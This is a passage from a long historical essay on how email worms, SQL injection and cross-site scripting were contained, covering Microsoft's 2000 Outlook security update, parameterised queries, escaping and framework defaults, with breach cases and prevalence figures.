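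Microsoft had been reluctant to build such defences into Outlook. Lisa Gurry, a product manager for Office, told Computerworld that the company had worried that security features would take away much of the program's appeal and functionality (*Microsoft Secures Outlook*, 2000). Computerworld overstates this as a reluctance to add any anti-virus measures, because the warning patch already existed, although that patch left every feature in place.

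After ILOVEYOU, leaving Outlook unchanged looked riskier. Directions on Microsoft's *New Outlook Patch Prevents Spread of E-Mail-Based Viruses* (June 2000) cites the danger to customers and Microsoft's potential liability if it failed to act. It adds that such worms spread too fast for antivirus companies to update their scanners in time.

On 15 May, eleven days after the outbreak, Microsoft (2000) announced the Outlook Email Security Update. Steven Sinofsky, the senior vice president in charge of Office, said the company had to take "the unprecedented step of limiting certain popular functionality in Outlook".

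### What the update did

The update had three main parts, which matched the stages of an attack by email.

Outlook checked each attachment's extension against two lists. It withheld files whose types were on the "Level 1" list, which included programs, scripts and shortcuts. Indiana University's *What is the Microsoft Outlook E-mail Security Update?* explains that the recipient could not open, save or print such a file, and saw only a notice giving its name. Outlook also warned people sending one that it might not get through. Users had to save files of "Level 2" types to disk before opening them.

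Like the later block on macros, this rule applies regardless of what a file's code does, so it is close to a structural fix for the file types on the list. But an attacker can look for a dangerous type that the list omits. A former Microsoft tester recalls that the company did not want to block another firm's file type, even a potentially dangerous one, and get sued.

The list did not include Word documents, so Melissa's attachment would still have arrived. For Word documents, the update instead raised Office's macro security to high, which disabled unsigned macros.

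The second part, the Object Model Guard, required the user's permission when an outside program tried to read addresses or send mail. Protecting the address book alone was not enough, because a program could also collect addresses from old messages, quoted replies or search results. Users could allow a program to read addresses for up to ten minutes, so that synchronising an organiser did not produce a prompt for every contact.

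Sending was stricter, because each message needed its own approval and the "Yes" button did not work for the first five seconds. People could click past the prompt, as they did with macro warnings, but the delay slowed a worm even if it could press the button itself. A worm sending one message to each of a thousand addresses would have needed well over an hour, whereas ILOVEYOU sent its messages almost at once.

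Outlook could display messages as web pages, which may contain scripts. According to Symantec, an antivirus company, many worms ran when the user merely previewed a message. Windows sorts web content into security zones with different rules, and the Outlook security update changed Outlook's default to the restricted zone, where most scripts do not run automatically. The update's final version turned off scripting in that zone altogether, according to Slepner's *Outlook Security Update Now Available*.

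### Objections and a short delay

Bekker (2000), in *Microsoft Releases "Love Bug" Fix*, warned that the fix might affect users more than the worms had. The fix disrupted synchronisation with Palm and Windows CE handhelds and broke mail merge when people started it from Word. Bekker listed 13 software makers whose products the fix affected, including Novell, Palm and Research In Motion, maker of the BlackBerry.

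To remove the update from Outlook 2000, customers had to uninstall all of Office and reinstall it. Alex Polomski, who managed networks for the Massachusetts Department of Education, told Computerworld that distributing such an update would be a nightmare. An IT coordinator at a medical centre in California preferred to wait for the next version of Outlook. John Pescatore, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, thought Microsoft had rushed the update out to answer criticism.

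The complaints that the block was too broad were partly complaints about blocking by file type at all, since a block that let through every attachment someone needed would also have let through worms. The lack of an uninstaller was a separate mistake and probably a serious one. A cautious company could not try the update and then remove it, so it had a good reason not to install it.

Microsoft kept the strict defaults but gave administrators a way to loosen them. Webster (2000) reported in *TechWeb* on 26 May that Microsoft was delaying the update until the following week to add these controls. Microsoft's former tester describes a "huge backlash" against a test version that lacked some or all of them, and wonders how anyone had expected to get away with leaving them out. The finished update, released in June, let administrators choose which file types to allow and how the prompts behaved,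 but only if their organisation used Exchange, Microsoft's mail server.

The outside experts who advised other Outlook users still called the update the "HELL patch" and made badges showing it in flames. Microsoft had changed who could adjust the settings but kept the settings themselves. After similar complaints about its macro block in 2022, Microsoft withdrew the block for about three weeks.

### From optional download to default

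At first the update protected only people who downloaded it. Microsoft then included it in the second service pack for Office 2000 and built it into Outlook 2002, which went on sale in 2001. Users of Outlook 2002 could not uninstall it. According to Smith, writing on Linux.com, the new version blocked 39 types of attachment by default, including some with legitimate business uses.

Safari Books Online's *Working with Attachments*, a chapter from a guide to Office, calls Outlook 2002 "ruthless" with attached files. Daily (2003), in *Relaxing Outlook 2002 Attachment Security*, reports that Outlook's attachment blocking led many frustrated users to call the help desk, and explains how to get around it. Outlook's menus had no option for this, so people had to edit the Windows registry, a database of system settings, or install a free add-on. An administrator who installed the add-on for a user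 could not stop that user from changing the settings again.

The list kept growing despite the complaints. Microsoft's *Taking Steps to Secure Outlook*, written when Outlook 2003 was the latest version, puts the number of file types blocked by default at 71. In June 2005 the former tester commented on the second blog post that completely blocking access had once seemed a major step but "now it's a given". Microsoft's *Attachment file types restricted by Office Outlook 2007*, an administrator's guide for the next version, still points readers to an article calling blocked attachments the feature "you love to hate".

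Microsoft relaxed the prompts sooner. Outlook 2007 stopped showing them by default when the computer was running up-to-date antivirus software, to spare users and developers excessive warnings (Gregg, 2006, *Code Security Changes in Outlook 2007*). The change made the guard depend on the antivirus software's filtering, although by then worms relied less on Outlook.

Mail providers were meanwhile adding their own filters, which protected even people who never updated their computers. In May 2000, Yahoo chose Symantec to scan attachments in its free mail service, and Ford signed up for an outside filtering service after ILOVEYOU. By 2007 one such service, Postini, handled mail for more than 35,000 businesses and blocked about a billion messages a day, according to its owner, Google (*1 billion messages not served*, 2007). Most of those messages were presumably spam. Some organisations, such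 as Indiana University, also blocked attachments by type on their servers, so the protection no longer depended on which mail program people used.

### Kournikova and Mydoom

In February 2001 a script disguised as a picture of the tennis player Anna Kournikova emailed itself to everyone in its victims' Outlook address books. It used the same two features as ILOVEYOU. Its file type had been on Microsoft's blocked list for eight months, so an updated copy of Outlook with default settings would have blocked it. But Mikko Hypponen of the security company F-Secure said in InternetNews' *Onthefly Worm Flies Around the Net* that early reports showed it spreading almost as fast as ILOVEYOU.

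Computerworld's *Virus proves systems still vulnerable* notes that the worm's creator built it with a crude toolkit, and treats its quick spread as proof of lax security at companies. Bekker (2001), in *Security Companies Quickly Defeated Kournikova*, wrote that the worm did barely any harm and that antivirus companies had countered it within hours. Both can be right, since the outbreak was short but could happen only because so many people had not installed a free fix that was already available. Outlook 2002 was not yet on sale, so everyone who had the protection had needed to install it separately.

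The Mydoom worm of January 2004 sent mail with its own built-in software, according to Virus Bulletin's *Throwback Thursday* (2019). It collected addresses from the infected computer and made up others by putting common first names in front of the domains it found. Because Mydoom did not use Outlook, the Object Model Guard could not stop it.

At its height, Mydoom was in one of every 12 emails, compared with one in 17 for Sobig, the worst worm of the year before, according to figures from the email security company MessageLabs in eWeek's *MyDoom E-Mail Worm Spreading Quickly*. F-Secure estimated that Mydoom infected only 200,000 to 300,000 computers, according to ITPro's *Timeline*, but each one could send a great deal of mail.

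Microsoft had expected this. The former tester says the 2000 update was meant to stop viruses from using Outlook, because virus writers would find other ways to send mail. The Outlook test team held a contest to write programs that sent mail without Outlook, and the tester's entry was 11 lines long and took about ten minutes to write. Closing the second feature therefore helped only for a while. The first still mattered because somebody had to run the attachment. Mydoom could spread through other companies' mail programs as well as old copies of Outlook, so slow adoption of Microsoft's update explains only part of its success.

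Another worm of 2004, Bagle, got around blocking by file type. It travelled in a password-protected ZIP archive, with the password in the message. ZIP files were too useful to ban, and a scanner could not easily look inside a locked one. The recipient had to open the archive and then run the program, and enough people did for the worm to spread. Attackers later used container files in a similar way to get around the Mark of the Web.

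### What declined

MessageLabs published the share of its customers' incoming email that carried a virus. Out-Law, a law firm's news service, reported the figures up to 2004. Global Security Mag's *Symantec announces MessageLabs Intelligence 2008 Annual Security Report* gave those for 2007 and 2008, and Dark Reading's *MessageLabs '09 Report* gave the last.

| Period | Emails carrying a virus |
|---|---|
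| 2002 | 0.3% |
| 2003 | 0.5% |
| First half of 2004 | Just over 8% |
| 2007 | 0.85% |
| 2008 | 0.70% |
| 2009 | 0.35% |

The share fell by about 96 percent from its 2004 peak to 2009. The peak came three years after blocking became the default in new copies of Outlook, as one would expect if older copies stayed in use and worms no longer needed Outlook. If containment means a default fix followed by a measured decline, the mass-mailing worm was contained by about 2007, eight years after Melissa.

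The decline is less complete than it looks. The 2009 figure only returns to the level of 2002, and total email had grown enormously, mostly with spam, so the same share meant many more infected messages. Google's Postini recorded its highest level of virus attacks ever in 2007, when the infected share measured by MessageLabs was already far below its peak. Dark Reading attributes the fall in 2009 to attackers making more variants and sending fewer copies of each, from about 10,400 emails per strain in 2008 to about 5,800. This tactic helps avoid filters that learn from earlier copies, which suggests that some attackers had adapted instead of giving up.

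Other attackers replaced the attachment with a link, which has no file type for a mail program to block. Help Net Security's *Rogue bots and social networking* reports that links made up 61.1 percent of the malware MessageLabs found in email in February 2008. Almost all of those links came from Storm, a single network of infected computers, so the month was exceptional, but the shift toward links lasted.

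In the first quarter of 2026, 78 percent of email threats used links, according to Microsoft's *Email threat landscape*. Malicious attachments and other payloads made up 19 percent in January and 13 percent in both February and March. The main aim was still to steal passwords.

Exceptions to blocking rules remain a weakness, as they were when Outlook users edited the registry to get blocked files back. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) for the third quarter describes malicious messages that imitated familiar business services and exposed the risks of security overrides. Attackers can also move quickly without a worm. In the second quarter, Microsoft observed an automated fraud campaign that reached more than 67,000 users at 42,000 organisations in under three hours.

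## SQL injection: an early fix that spread slowly

Microsoft could limit macros and attachments by changing its own software, but no company could do the same for SQL injection, because the flaw was in the code of individual websites, which many different programmers had written for different owners. Programmers on the main business systems already had a reliable fix when the first public description of the flaw appeared in 1998, but many kept writing vulnerable code for another two decades.

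### How a surname breaks a query

A website that keeps customer records usually stores them in a database, a separate program that takes commands in a language called SQL (Structured Query Language). To look up a customer named Smith, the site sends a command known as a query:

```
SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = 'Smith'
```

This query retrieves every entry in the customer table with the surname Smith. The quotation marks show where the name starts and ends. The obvious way to write such a query is to join the part before the name, whatever the visitor typed, and a closing quotation mark.

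That works until someone looks up O'Brien:

```
SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = 'O'Brien'
```

The database reads the apostrophe in O'Brien as the closing quotation mark, so it takes the customer's name to be O. The remaining text, Brien and a stray quotation mark, is not valid SQL, so the database returns an error and the visitor sees a broken page.

O'Brien's name became part of the command by accident. An attacker can do the same thing deliberately by entering text that completes the query and then adds another valid command. Joel on Software's *What's a SQL Injection Bug?* (2006) gives an example in which a search for a name deletes a whole table of accounts. Attackers can also copy or alter the entire database, and David C notes that in some cases they can run code on the database server.

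### Sending the structure first

To make a parameterised query, the programmer writes a placeholder where the name will go:

```
SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = ?
```

The site and the database then go through four steps.

1. The site sends the query with the placeholder still in it.
2. The database parses the query, working out which table to search, which column to look at and what comparison to make.
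3. The site sends the value, O'Brien, separately.
4. The database looks for entries whose surname consists of those seven characters.

The database finished looking for commands in the second step, so it treats the apostrophe that arrives in the third as just another character. It also treats an attacker's text as a surname, and the search finds no matching customer. This is a structural fix because it works whatever the text contains. Language models have no such separate channel for values.

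*Formal Analysis of Vulnerabilities of Web Applications Based on SQL Injection* (2016) compares parameterised queries with sanitising, in which the site filters the user's text by removing or neutralising special characters before adding it to the query. For instance, the site can double the apostrophe in O'Brien, and SQL then treats the pair as one apostrophe within the name. The paper favours parameterised queries because programmers may sanitise badly or overlook a case.

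A placeholder in a parameterised query can stand for a value but not for part of the query's structure, such as the name of the column to sort by. If a page lets visitors choose how to sort a list, the programmer has to match their choice against a fixed set of columns, because inserting it directly into the query would allow SQL injection again.

### Phrack, December 1998

The first public description of SQL injection appeared on Christmas Day 1998 in Phrack, an online magazine for hackers. *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities* (rain.forest.puppy, 1998) covers a series of weaknesses in web software for Windows, ending with this one. Its author was Jeff Forristal, writing as Rain Forest Puppy, according to *Jeff Forristal*, his speaker page for the Black Hat security conference.

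A colleague of Forristal's had already reported the flaw to Microsoft, which made the database, SQL Server 6.5. By Forristal's account, the company answered that this was not a problem and that nobody needed to do anything to stop it. Forristal found the answer "hilarious". Microsoft had a case, since its database was carrying out valid commands from a website that had permission to send them. The mistake was in the website's code, which Microsoft had not written. But Microsoft also made tools for building such sites, and one of them gave programmers no good way to avoid the flaw.

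That tool was a simple file format for database pages, called IDC. It doubled apostrophes automatically, so it would have handled O'Brien correctly. Forristal pointed out that a number in a query has no quotation marks around it, so an attacker typing into a field meant for a phone number doesn't need an apostrophe. Doubling apostrophes did not stop these attacks. Forristal advised people using IDC files to switch to ASP, Microsoft's more capable system for building web pages, where programmers could add their own checks.

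Forristal also saw that an attacker did not need a password, because the website had already logged in to the database. A firewall between the website and the database did not stop the attack, because the injected command travelled with the site's ordinary queries. The website was a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. In Forristal's example of typical ASP code, the site logged in as the database's administrator, which gave an injected command far more power than a phone directory needed.

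The article described the flaw too narrowly. Forristal attributed it to SQL Server accepting several commands in one batch. He had tested no other database, and he asked readers whether Oracle and Informix had the same problem. Batches make an attack easier, but the apostrophe in O'Brien ends the value early in any SQL database. A reader could have concluded that the flaw affected only one Microsoft product, which few websites used. Forristal later recalled in eSecurity Planet's interview *How Was SQL Injection Discovered?* that many sites of the time ran on simple Microsoft Access databases instead.

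Forristal's advice was better than the diagnosis, and the structural fix was in print from the start. The article recommended doubling apostrophes and checking that numeric input was numeric. The structural fix, which it called "best of all", was to keep raw SQL out of web applications and pass the visitor's text as parameters to procedures stored on the database server. This works as long as the stored procedure does not itself join the text into a query.

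### A fix sold as a way to save time

Parameterised queries were several years old by then. ODBC, an interface Microsoft introduced in 1992 to let programs use different databases, had functions for preparing a query and supplying its values later. Java added the same feature in early 1997. Its documentation described a prepared query as an efficient way to run the same command many times, since the database parsed it only once.

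A programmer who read that description and needed to run a query only once per page had little reason to use the fix. Like AT&T's separate signalling link, it was built mainly for speed and also happened to improve security. But AT&T owned the network and could install the link itself.

The fix was not available everywhere. Many small websites combined PHP, a language for building web pages, with the free database MySQL, which had no prepared queries until version 4.1 in 2004. Invicti (2021), a company that sells software for finding flaws in websites, suggests that many of the remaining cases are in old applications from before such tools existed. That excuses PHP sites of the early 2000s more than sites built with Java or Microsoft's tools, which already supported prepared queries.

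### Why programmers went on joining text

Joining text is one of the first things a programmer learns, and a query built that way passes an ordinary test because a search for Smith works whether or not the query is safe. A columnist in eWeek's *Inoculating Yourself Against SQL Injection* admitted writing such code and asked, "who knew at the time?" Readers of the hackers' magazine Phrack knew, but few people building a shop's website read it. They learned from tutorials and other people's code, which often joined text because it made the example shorter. Questions about PHP on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow contained the flaw about as often after the language gained better protections as before.

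PHP's default settings also hid the problem. For years the language put a backslash in front of every apostrophe that a visitor submitted. This stopped the simplest attacks but not those made through numeric fields, which need no apostrophe, and on some sites it left stray backslashes in names, such as `O\'Brien`. PHP's developers came to regard the feature as a mistake and removed it in 2012.

Old code was harder to fix because someone had to find and rewrite each query, though much of this work was mechanical. *A Detailed Survey on Various Aspects of SQL Injection in Web Applications* (2012) describes an experiment by Thomas and colleagues, whose program replaced 94 percent of the SQL injection flaws in four open-source projects with automatically generated prepared queries. All four projects used Java, and one, WebGoat, is a training application with deliberate flaws, so real business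 software might have been harder to convert. Even so, the result suggests that technical difficulty was only part of the reason old code stayed vulnerable.

Fixing a site also required someone to take responsibility for its code. A small business might have paid a freelancer to build its site years earlier and have nobody on staff who could read the code. The database maker could say that its product worked as designed, as Microsoft did in 1998, and the makers of the programming language could point to the safe functions in the manual. None of them could ship a single update that changed how most sites behaved, as Microsoft did for most copies of Outlook in use.

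### The harm

For about ten years, SQL injection did too little visible damage to force a change. Tom Cross, manager of IBM's X-Force security research, said in eWeek's *An Unpleasant Anniversary* (2009) that criminals had worked out how to exploit it broadly only in the previous 12 to 18 months. Office macros had a similar gap between the first warnings and the first outbreak.

The largest theft of that period was at Heartland Payment Systems, which processed card payments for American shops and restaurants. In August 2009, US prosecutors charged Albert Gonzalez and two unnamed accomplices with stealing more than 130 million card numbers from Heartland and other companies. According to the indictment, the attackers got into Heartland's corporate network through SQL injection in December 2007 and then moved to the systems that handled payments. The breach cost Heartland roughly $140 million,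 most of it in settlements with card companies and banks.

In 2008 other attackers automated the method. Their programs searched the web for pages that ran on Microsoft's web software and tried to inject a command into each one that would insert a link to a malicious script into text stored in the database. Affected sites then served the script to their visitors. F-Secure found more than half a million altered pages in April alone. Microsoft replied that the attackers had exploited poor practice by the people who built the sites, not a flaw in its products. It had given essentially the same answer ten years earlier, but in June it also released or recommended three free tools to help website owners find the flaw in their sites or block attacks.

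TalkTalk, a British phone and internet provider, lost the personal details of 156,959 customers in October 2015, including the bank details of 15,656. Britain's data protection regulator found that the attacker had got in through old web pages that TalkTalk had acquired in 2009 when it bought Tiscali's British business. TalkTalk did not know that the pages were still reachable. The pages used database software with a bug that the software's maker had released a fix for more than three years earlier. Attackers had already used SQL injection against the same pages in July and September, and TalkTalk had not noticed.

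The 2023 attack on MOVEit Transfer, a product that organisations use to exchange large files, showed how much harm a single SQL injection flaw can do. The flaw was in the product's web pages, and Progress Software, which makes MOVEit, did not know about it. A criminal group called Cl0p began exploiting it in late May and stole files from many customers. The security company Emsisoft eventually counted more than 2,700 affected organisations and over 90 million affected people. Many of these organisations had never bought MOVEit and lost data because a supplier, such as a payroll company, used it.

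### What spread the fix

The most effective change was to make the safe method the easy one. From the early 2000s, programmers increasingly used frameworks, ready-made code that handles routine website tasks such as querying the database. In Django, a framework released in 2005, a programmer asks for customers whose surname matches a value, and the framework writes the query and sends the value separately, so the programmer doesn't need to know about SQL injection. Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025) says the flaw became manageable because developers could draw a firm line between commands and input, and libraries and frameworks could enforce it.

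PHP made a similar change in December 2015, when PHP 7 dropped the original functions for MySQL. Those functions accepted only a finished query, so programmers had to build it by joining pieces of text. Sites that still used them stopped working when their owners upgraded. The replacements support parameterised queries but also accept joined text, as most frameworks do for unusual queries. WordPress, the most widely used system for building websites, supplies a function for inserting values safely, but add-on developers have to remember to call it.

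Payment-card rules gave businesses a financial reason to look for the flaw. The card companies' joint security standard, first issued in December 2004, required merchants and processors to protect their web applications against injection. From June 2008, they also had to either get the code of their public web applications reviewed or put a firewall in front of those applications to filter traffic. A company that chose the firewall could satisfy this rule without changing its queries.

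The Heartland case shows how much such rules depend on enforcement. Assessors certified the company as compliant in April 2008, when, according to prosecutors, the attackers were already inside its systems. Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies in March 2009, after the theft became public. The standard probably still helped at companies where nobody had been responsible for checking, because it made them pay someone to do it.

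Automated scanners made it easier to check sites for flaws. According to Invicti, its scanner follows every link on a site, maps the places where a visitor can enter something, and tests each one for known kinds of flaw. The owner doesn't need the source code or the original programmer to run it. The scanner only reports flaws, so someone still has to repair them.

Fines for SQL injection breaches came late and were small. In 2016 the British regulator fined TalkTalk £400,000, then a record, under a legal maximum of £500,000. TalkTalk put the total cost of the attack at about £60 million, so the fine added less than 1 percent. European data protection law raised the maximum to 4 percent of a company's worldwide turnover in 2018. By then, the main frameworks had been parameterising queries for years.

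On 25 March 2024, after MOVEit, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint alert urging senior executives at technology manufacturers to order a formal review of their code (CISA, 2024). CISA's *Secure by Design Alert* notes that others had classed SQL injection as an "unforgivable" vulnerability since at least 2007. In January 2025, IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre, published guidance that described putting a user's input directly into a query as dangerous, and as a significant risk to national security in products that serve critical infrastructure.

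There is no penalty for ignoring these documents. CISA returned to the subject in August 2026 with a review of two years of vulnerabilities, which Zorz (2026) covers in *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes*. The agency says such old flaws survive because of the culture of software companies, not because they are technically hard to fix. Zorz notes that CISA has urged manufacturers for years to build security in from the start, and that too many have moved too slowly. The agency's explanation is convincing for SQL injection, because the fix is free and already built into the tools most programmers use.

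### Whether the flaw is now rare

David C writes that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, that a decade of breaches led to better defaults, and that the attacks are "now rarely seen in websites". David C gives no figures for the peak, but the date fits Cross's 2009 remark and the thefts of the time. The claim that the attacks are now rare is easier to test, because several people have measured how many sites have the flaw.

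Michael Sutton found SQL injection in 11.3 percent of web applications in a small research project that Joel on Software cited in 2006. eSecurity Planet's *Most Common Web Security Attack Not SQL Injection* reports that WhiteHat Security found it in 7 percent of the customer sites it tested. It was only the 14th most common flaw in WhiteHat's results, which surprised the company's founder, Jeremiah Grossman. Acunetix (2016), whose scanner Invicti now sells, reported a minor reduction. Invicti's later figures come from 3,500 randomly chosen customer targets.

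| Year of data | Tested | Share with SQL injection |
|---|---|---|
| About 2006 | Web applications, by Michael Sutton | 11.3% |
| 2012 | Websites of WhiteHat's customers | 7% |
| 2019 | Targets scanned by Invicti | 8% |
| 2020 | Targets scanned by Invicti | 7% |

These figures suggest a fall before 2012 and very little change over the next eight years. The comparison is rough because they come from different methods and groups of sites. Invicti's targets also included servers and network devices, many of which may have no database behind them, so the share among its customers' websites could have been higher than 7 percent. Even 7 percent is more than most people would call rare, although David C was writing about attacks, five years after the last of these measurements, and a site can have the flaw without ever being attacked.

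Two well-known rankings appear to contradict David C more directly. MITRE, the non-profit that maintains a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, ranks SQL injection second in its *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses*, up from third the year before. OWASP, a non-profit that works on web security, ranks injection fifth in its 2025 Top 10, down from third in 2021. Injection topped OWASP's list in 2010, 2013 and 2017.

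The rankings differ because they count different things. MITRE starts from CVE records, the public, numbered reports of flaws in particular products. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) describes a data set of 39,080 records published between June 2024 and June 2025, and a score for each type of weakness:

score = 100 × frequency × severity

Frequency is the number of records for that weakness, rescaled so that the rarest weakness gets 0 and the most common gets 1. Severity is the average seriousness of those records, rescaled in a similar way. A weakness with a frequency of 0.5 and a severity of 0.75 would score 37.5. The calculation leaves out the number of people who use the affected products.

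OWASP asks testing companies how many applications they examined and how many had at least one instance of each weakness, so an application with four vulnerable queries counts the same as one with 4,000. This measure comes closer to what David C describes, and OWASP calls SQL injection "low frequency/high impact". But the injection category, which fell from third to fifth, covers 38 weaknesses, including the far more frequent cross-site scripting, so its fall is little evidence about SQL injection alone. It also fell mainly because other categories rose past it.

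A flaw can become rarer on websites while the number of reports grows. If the developers of a framework used by a million sites make its queries safe, those sites become safer, but the number of reports doesn't change. If researchers then find the flaw in 50 student projects, the count rises by 50, although hardly anyone uses the software. The database behind GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists 29,023 vulnerabilities under SQL injection, including entries for a WordPress add-on for displaying rotating pictures and a free student management system.

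Wordfence's *2024 Annual WordPress Security Report* (2025) found that 58 percent of WordPress vulnerabilities of all types disclosed in 2024 were in software with fewer than 10,000 active installations, and only 19 percent were in software with 50,000 or more. About 35 percent of the vulnerabilities disclosed that year still had no fix in 2025, which suggests that many small add-ons have no one maintaining them.

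The total number of SQL injection reports has also grown. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) says that records of SQL injection rose by almost 1,000 in a year, and calls this unsurprising given the increase in records overall. *The State of SQL Injections* (2024), by Aikido, a company that sells security tools, predicted that the number of SQL injection vulnerabilities in open-source projects would rise from 2,264 in 2023 to 2,400 in 2024, even as their share of all vulnerabilities fell.

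Evidence of actual attacks is more favourable to David C. CISA catalogues vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, and MITRE's list shows how many of those entries involve each weakness. SQL injection has four, while OS command injection, which passes an outsider's text to the operating system instead of a database, has 20 despite ranking only ninth on MITRE's list. Yet MOVEit, which harmed thousands of organisations, would count as a single entry in such a catalogue.

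David C is therefore probably right about new sites built on mainstream frameworks but too optimistic about the web as a whole. Those frameworks made the fix the default during the 2000s, but the only measured decline is from about 11 percent of sites to about 7 percent, and it is partly obscured because different people did the counting over time. SQL injection meets the two conditions for containment less clearly than macros do, and the available figures don't support a firm date for when it was contained.

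## Cross-site scripting: a flaw reduced layer by layer

Cross-site scripting can't be stopped at a single point, as SQL injection can with a parameterised query, because the browser reads text, layout and code from one stream, and code can begin at many places in it. Since 2000, browser makers and website developers have added a series of partial defences, each covering some of what the others miss.

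### How a comment becomes code

A web page reaches the browser as one long text. It contains the words the visitor will read and markup, which is labels in angle brackets that tell the browser what to do with those words. For example, `<p>` starts a paragraph and `<b>` starts bold type. Some markup marks the text after it as a program, which the browser then runs. These programs, or scripts, are usually written in JavaScript, and they make maps scroll and new messages appear without reloading the page.

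Suppose a recipe site prints its readers' comments, and one reader types `<b>` before the words "thank you" but forgets to end the bold type. If the site pastes the comment in unchanged, the browser receives this:

```
<p>Lovely soup, <b>thank you</p>
<p>I used less salt.</p>
```

Nothing in the text shows that `<p>` came from the site and `<b>` from a reader. The browser finds no closing tag for the bold type, so the rest of the page turns bold too. If the reader had typed a script instead, it would have run in the browser of everyone who opened the page.

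Browsers normally prevent one site's scripts from reading another site's pages, so a game in one tab cannot read a bank account in the next. But the browser treats a script inside the recipe site's page as the site's own. The script can read what the visitor sees and types there, send it to the attacker, and make requests to the site as the signed-in visitor. This makes the browser a confused deputy, because it gives the attacker's code the visitor's authority. An encrypted connection doesn't prevent this, because the site itself sent the page.

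### A name and an advisory

The conditions for cross-site scripting existed by the mid-1990s. Grossman (2006), in *The origins of Cross-Site Scripting (XSS)*, recalls that when JavaScript arrived, many web pages were divided into frames, each showing a different document. Operators of discussion boards learned early to strip or escape code in messages because they expected strangers to post it.

In December 1999, researchers at Microsoft began studying a version that fewer people had expected. Many pages repeat what the visitor has just sent, as a search page does when it prints the search term above the results. An attacker could hide code in a link to such a page. Anyone who clicked the link would send the code to the site and get it back as part of the page. Site owners had overlooked this because nobody would knowingly send malicious code to themselves.

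On 16 January 2000, a small group of Microsoft engineers discussed six names for the flaw, including "Fraudulent Scripting" and "Unofficial Site Scripting". They agreed on "Cross Site Scripting" the next day, according to Microsoft's *Happy 10th birthday Cross-Site Scripting!* (2009). The name fitted an attack in which one site put code into another site's page. People later extended it to attacks through stored comments, which may involve only one site.

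The CERT Coordination Center, a security response group at Carnegie Mellon University, publicly warned of the flaw on 2 February 2000 in *Malicious HTML Tags Embedded in Client Web Requests* (2000), an advisory issued jointly with several US government bodies. The group had received no reports of anyone exploiting the flaw. It told web users that turning off scripts would protect them best but would disable functions that mattered to many of them. It advised users who kept scripts on to be careful about which links they followed. The group acknowledged that neither step was a complete solution and said that web developers would have to change their pages.

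On the same day, Microsoft's *Information on Cross-Site Scripting Security Vulnerability* (2000) told customers that the flaw could equally affect every vendor's products and came from common coding practices, not a defect in any product. Microsoft had made a similar argument about SQL injection in 1998, but this time it publicised the problem. Software makers could also fix a small part of it themselves, because some web servers came with vulnerable pages, such as a "not found" notice that repeated the requested address. Thousands of site owners had written the rest of the vulnerable code.

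### Samy

The first major worm to use the flaw appeared on MySpace, then the most popular social network. Members could add their own markup to their profiles, and MySpace ran a filter to remove scripts. In October 2005, a teenager named Samy Kamkar found a way to write a script that the filter missed but browsers still ran. When someone viewed Kamkar's profile, the script added Kamkar as a friend without the viewer's knowledge and copied itself into the viewer's profile. Each infected profile then did the same to its visitors. Kamkar expected to become famous, according to a timeline quoted in *Cross Site Scripting (XSS)*, Aboukhadijeh's material for Stanford students.

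Computerworld's *Teen uses worm to boost popularity* gives Kamkar's account of how the worm spread. It started just after midnight on 4 October and had produced about 200 friend requests after eight hours. After 13 hours, Kamkar had more than 2,500 new friends and another 6,400 requests. The count reached 200,000 a few hours later and then passed a million.

According to Help Net Security's *Cross-Site Scripting Worms and Viruses*, MySpace had about 32 million users, so the worm altered roughly 3 percent of profiles, and the company had to shut the site down to stop it. Accounts of the outage differ, but Livshits and Cui, of Microsoft Research, say it lasted two days.

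Samy spread further than Melissa in less time because users had only to view a profile rather than open an attachment, and all the profiles were on one site. Having one site also made the worm easier to remove, because MySpace could clean every profile itself, whereas with email worms each infected computer's owner had to act. The script did little harm beyond the outage, although it could have done anything on MySpace that its victims could do. Livshits and Cui list seven more worms of this type by January 2007, two on MySpace and one in Yahoo's email service.

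### Features that sites would not give up

MySpace could have prevented the worm by accepting only plain text, but people used the site for its personal pages. The site had 9.5 billion page views in September 2005, and its advertising income depended on those views. Email services had a similar problem because people expected formatted messages to keep their formatting.

Sites also choose to run other companies' code. An owner who wants advertisements, visitor statistics or a "like" button usually adds a script from the company that provides it, and that script runs with the site's full authority. Some owners take the security precaution of publishing a list of permitted script sources for browsers to enforce, and these lists are the best evidence of how much owners value other companies' scripts. *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues, 2016) found that 34 percent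 of the distinct lists in its sample allowed Google's visitor statistics service and about 14 percent allowed DoubleClick, Google's advertising network. The median list still had 12 entries, and the longest had 512.

Visitors could not easily do without scripts either. By the mid-2000s, those who followed the advice to turn them off could not use online maps and many email services properly. Defenders therefore had to find a way to let a site's own scripts run while blocking an attacker's.

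### Escaping by hand

Escaping means replacing characters that have a special meaning with codes that the browser displays as ordinary characters. A site that escapes the soup comment sends `&lt;b&gt;` in place of `<b>`. The browser then shows `<b>` on the screen instead of making the text bold. This works for any comment, including one that contains a script.

The 2000 advisory already recommended it. The advisory also told developers to accept only characters on an explicit list, because removing known dangerous characters from the input left other risks open.

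Programmers have to remember to escape outside text everywhere it enters a page, and a large site may have thousands of such places. They also have to choose the right kind of escaping for each place, because the special characters differ and the wrong kind can leave the flaw in place. Replacing angle brackets protects an ordinary paragraph, but an attacker whose text goes into the address behind a link, or into the middle of one of the site's scripts, may not need angle brackets.

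Escaping also doesn't suit a site that lets its readers use bold type. Such a site needs a sanitiser, a program that keeps harmless markup and removes the rest. This is a filter like the one on MySpace, and it fails whenever the browser runs something as code that the filter's author thought was harmless.

Eight years after the advisory, cross-site scripting was by a substantial margin the most commonly reported vulnerability in Microsoft's own online services. Microsoft's *saddle up for web app security or xssive force* (2008) called this unsurprising because web developers can so easily introduce the flaw by accident.

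### Templates that escape automatically

Most sites build pages from templates, which are pages with gaps for the parts that change. Around 2008, web frameworks began to escape whatever went into a gap unless the programmer turned this off, so a programmer who forgot about escaping still produced a safe page. Django, the framework that also generated safe database queries, made this the default that year, and Ruby on Rails followed in 2010.

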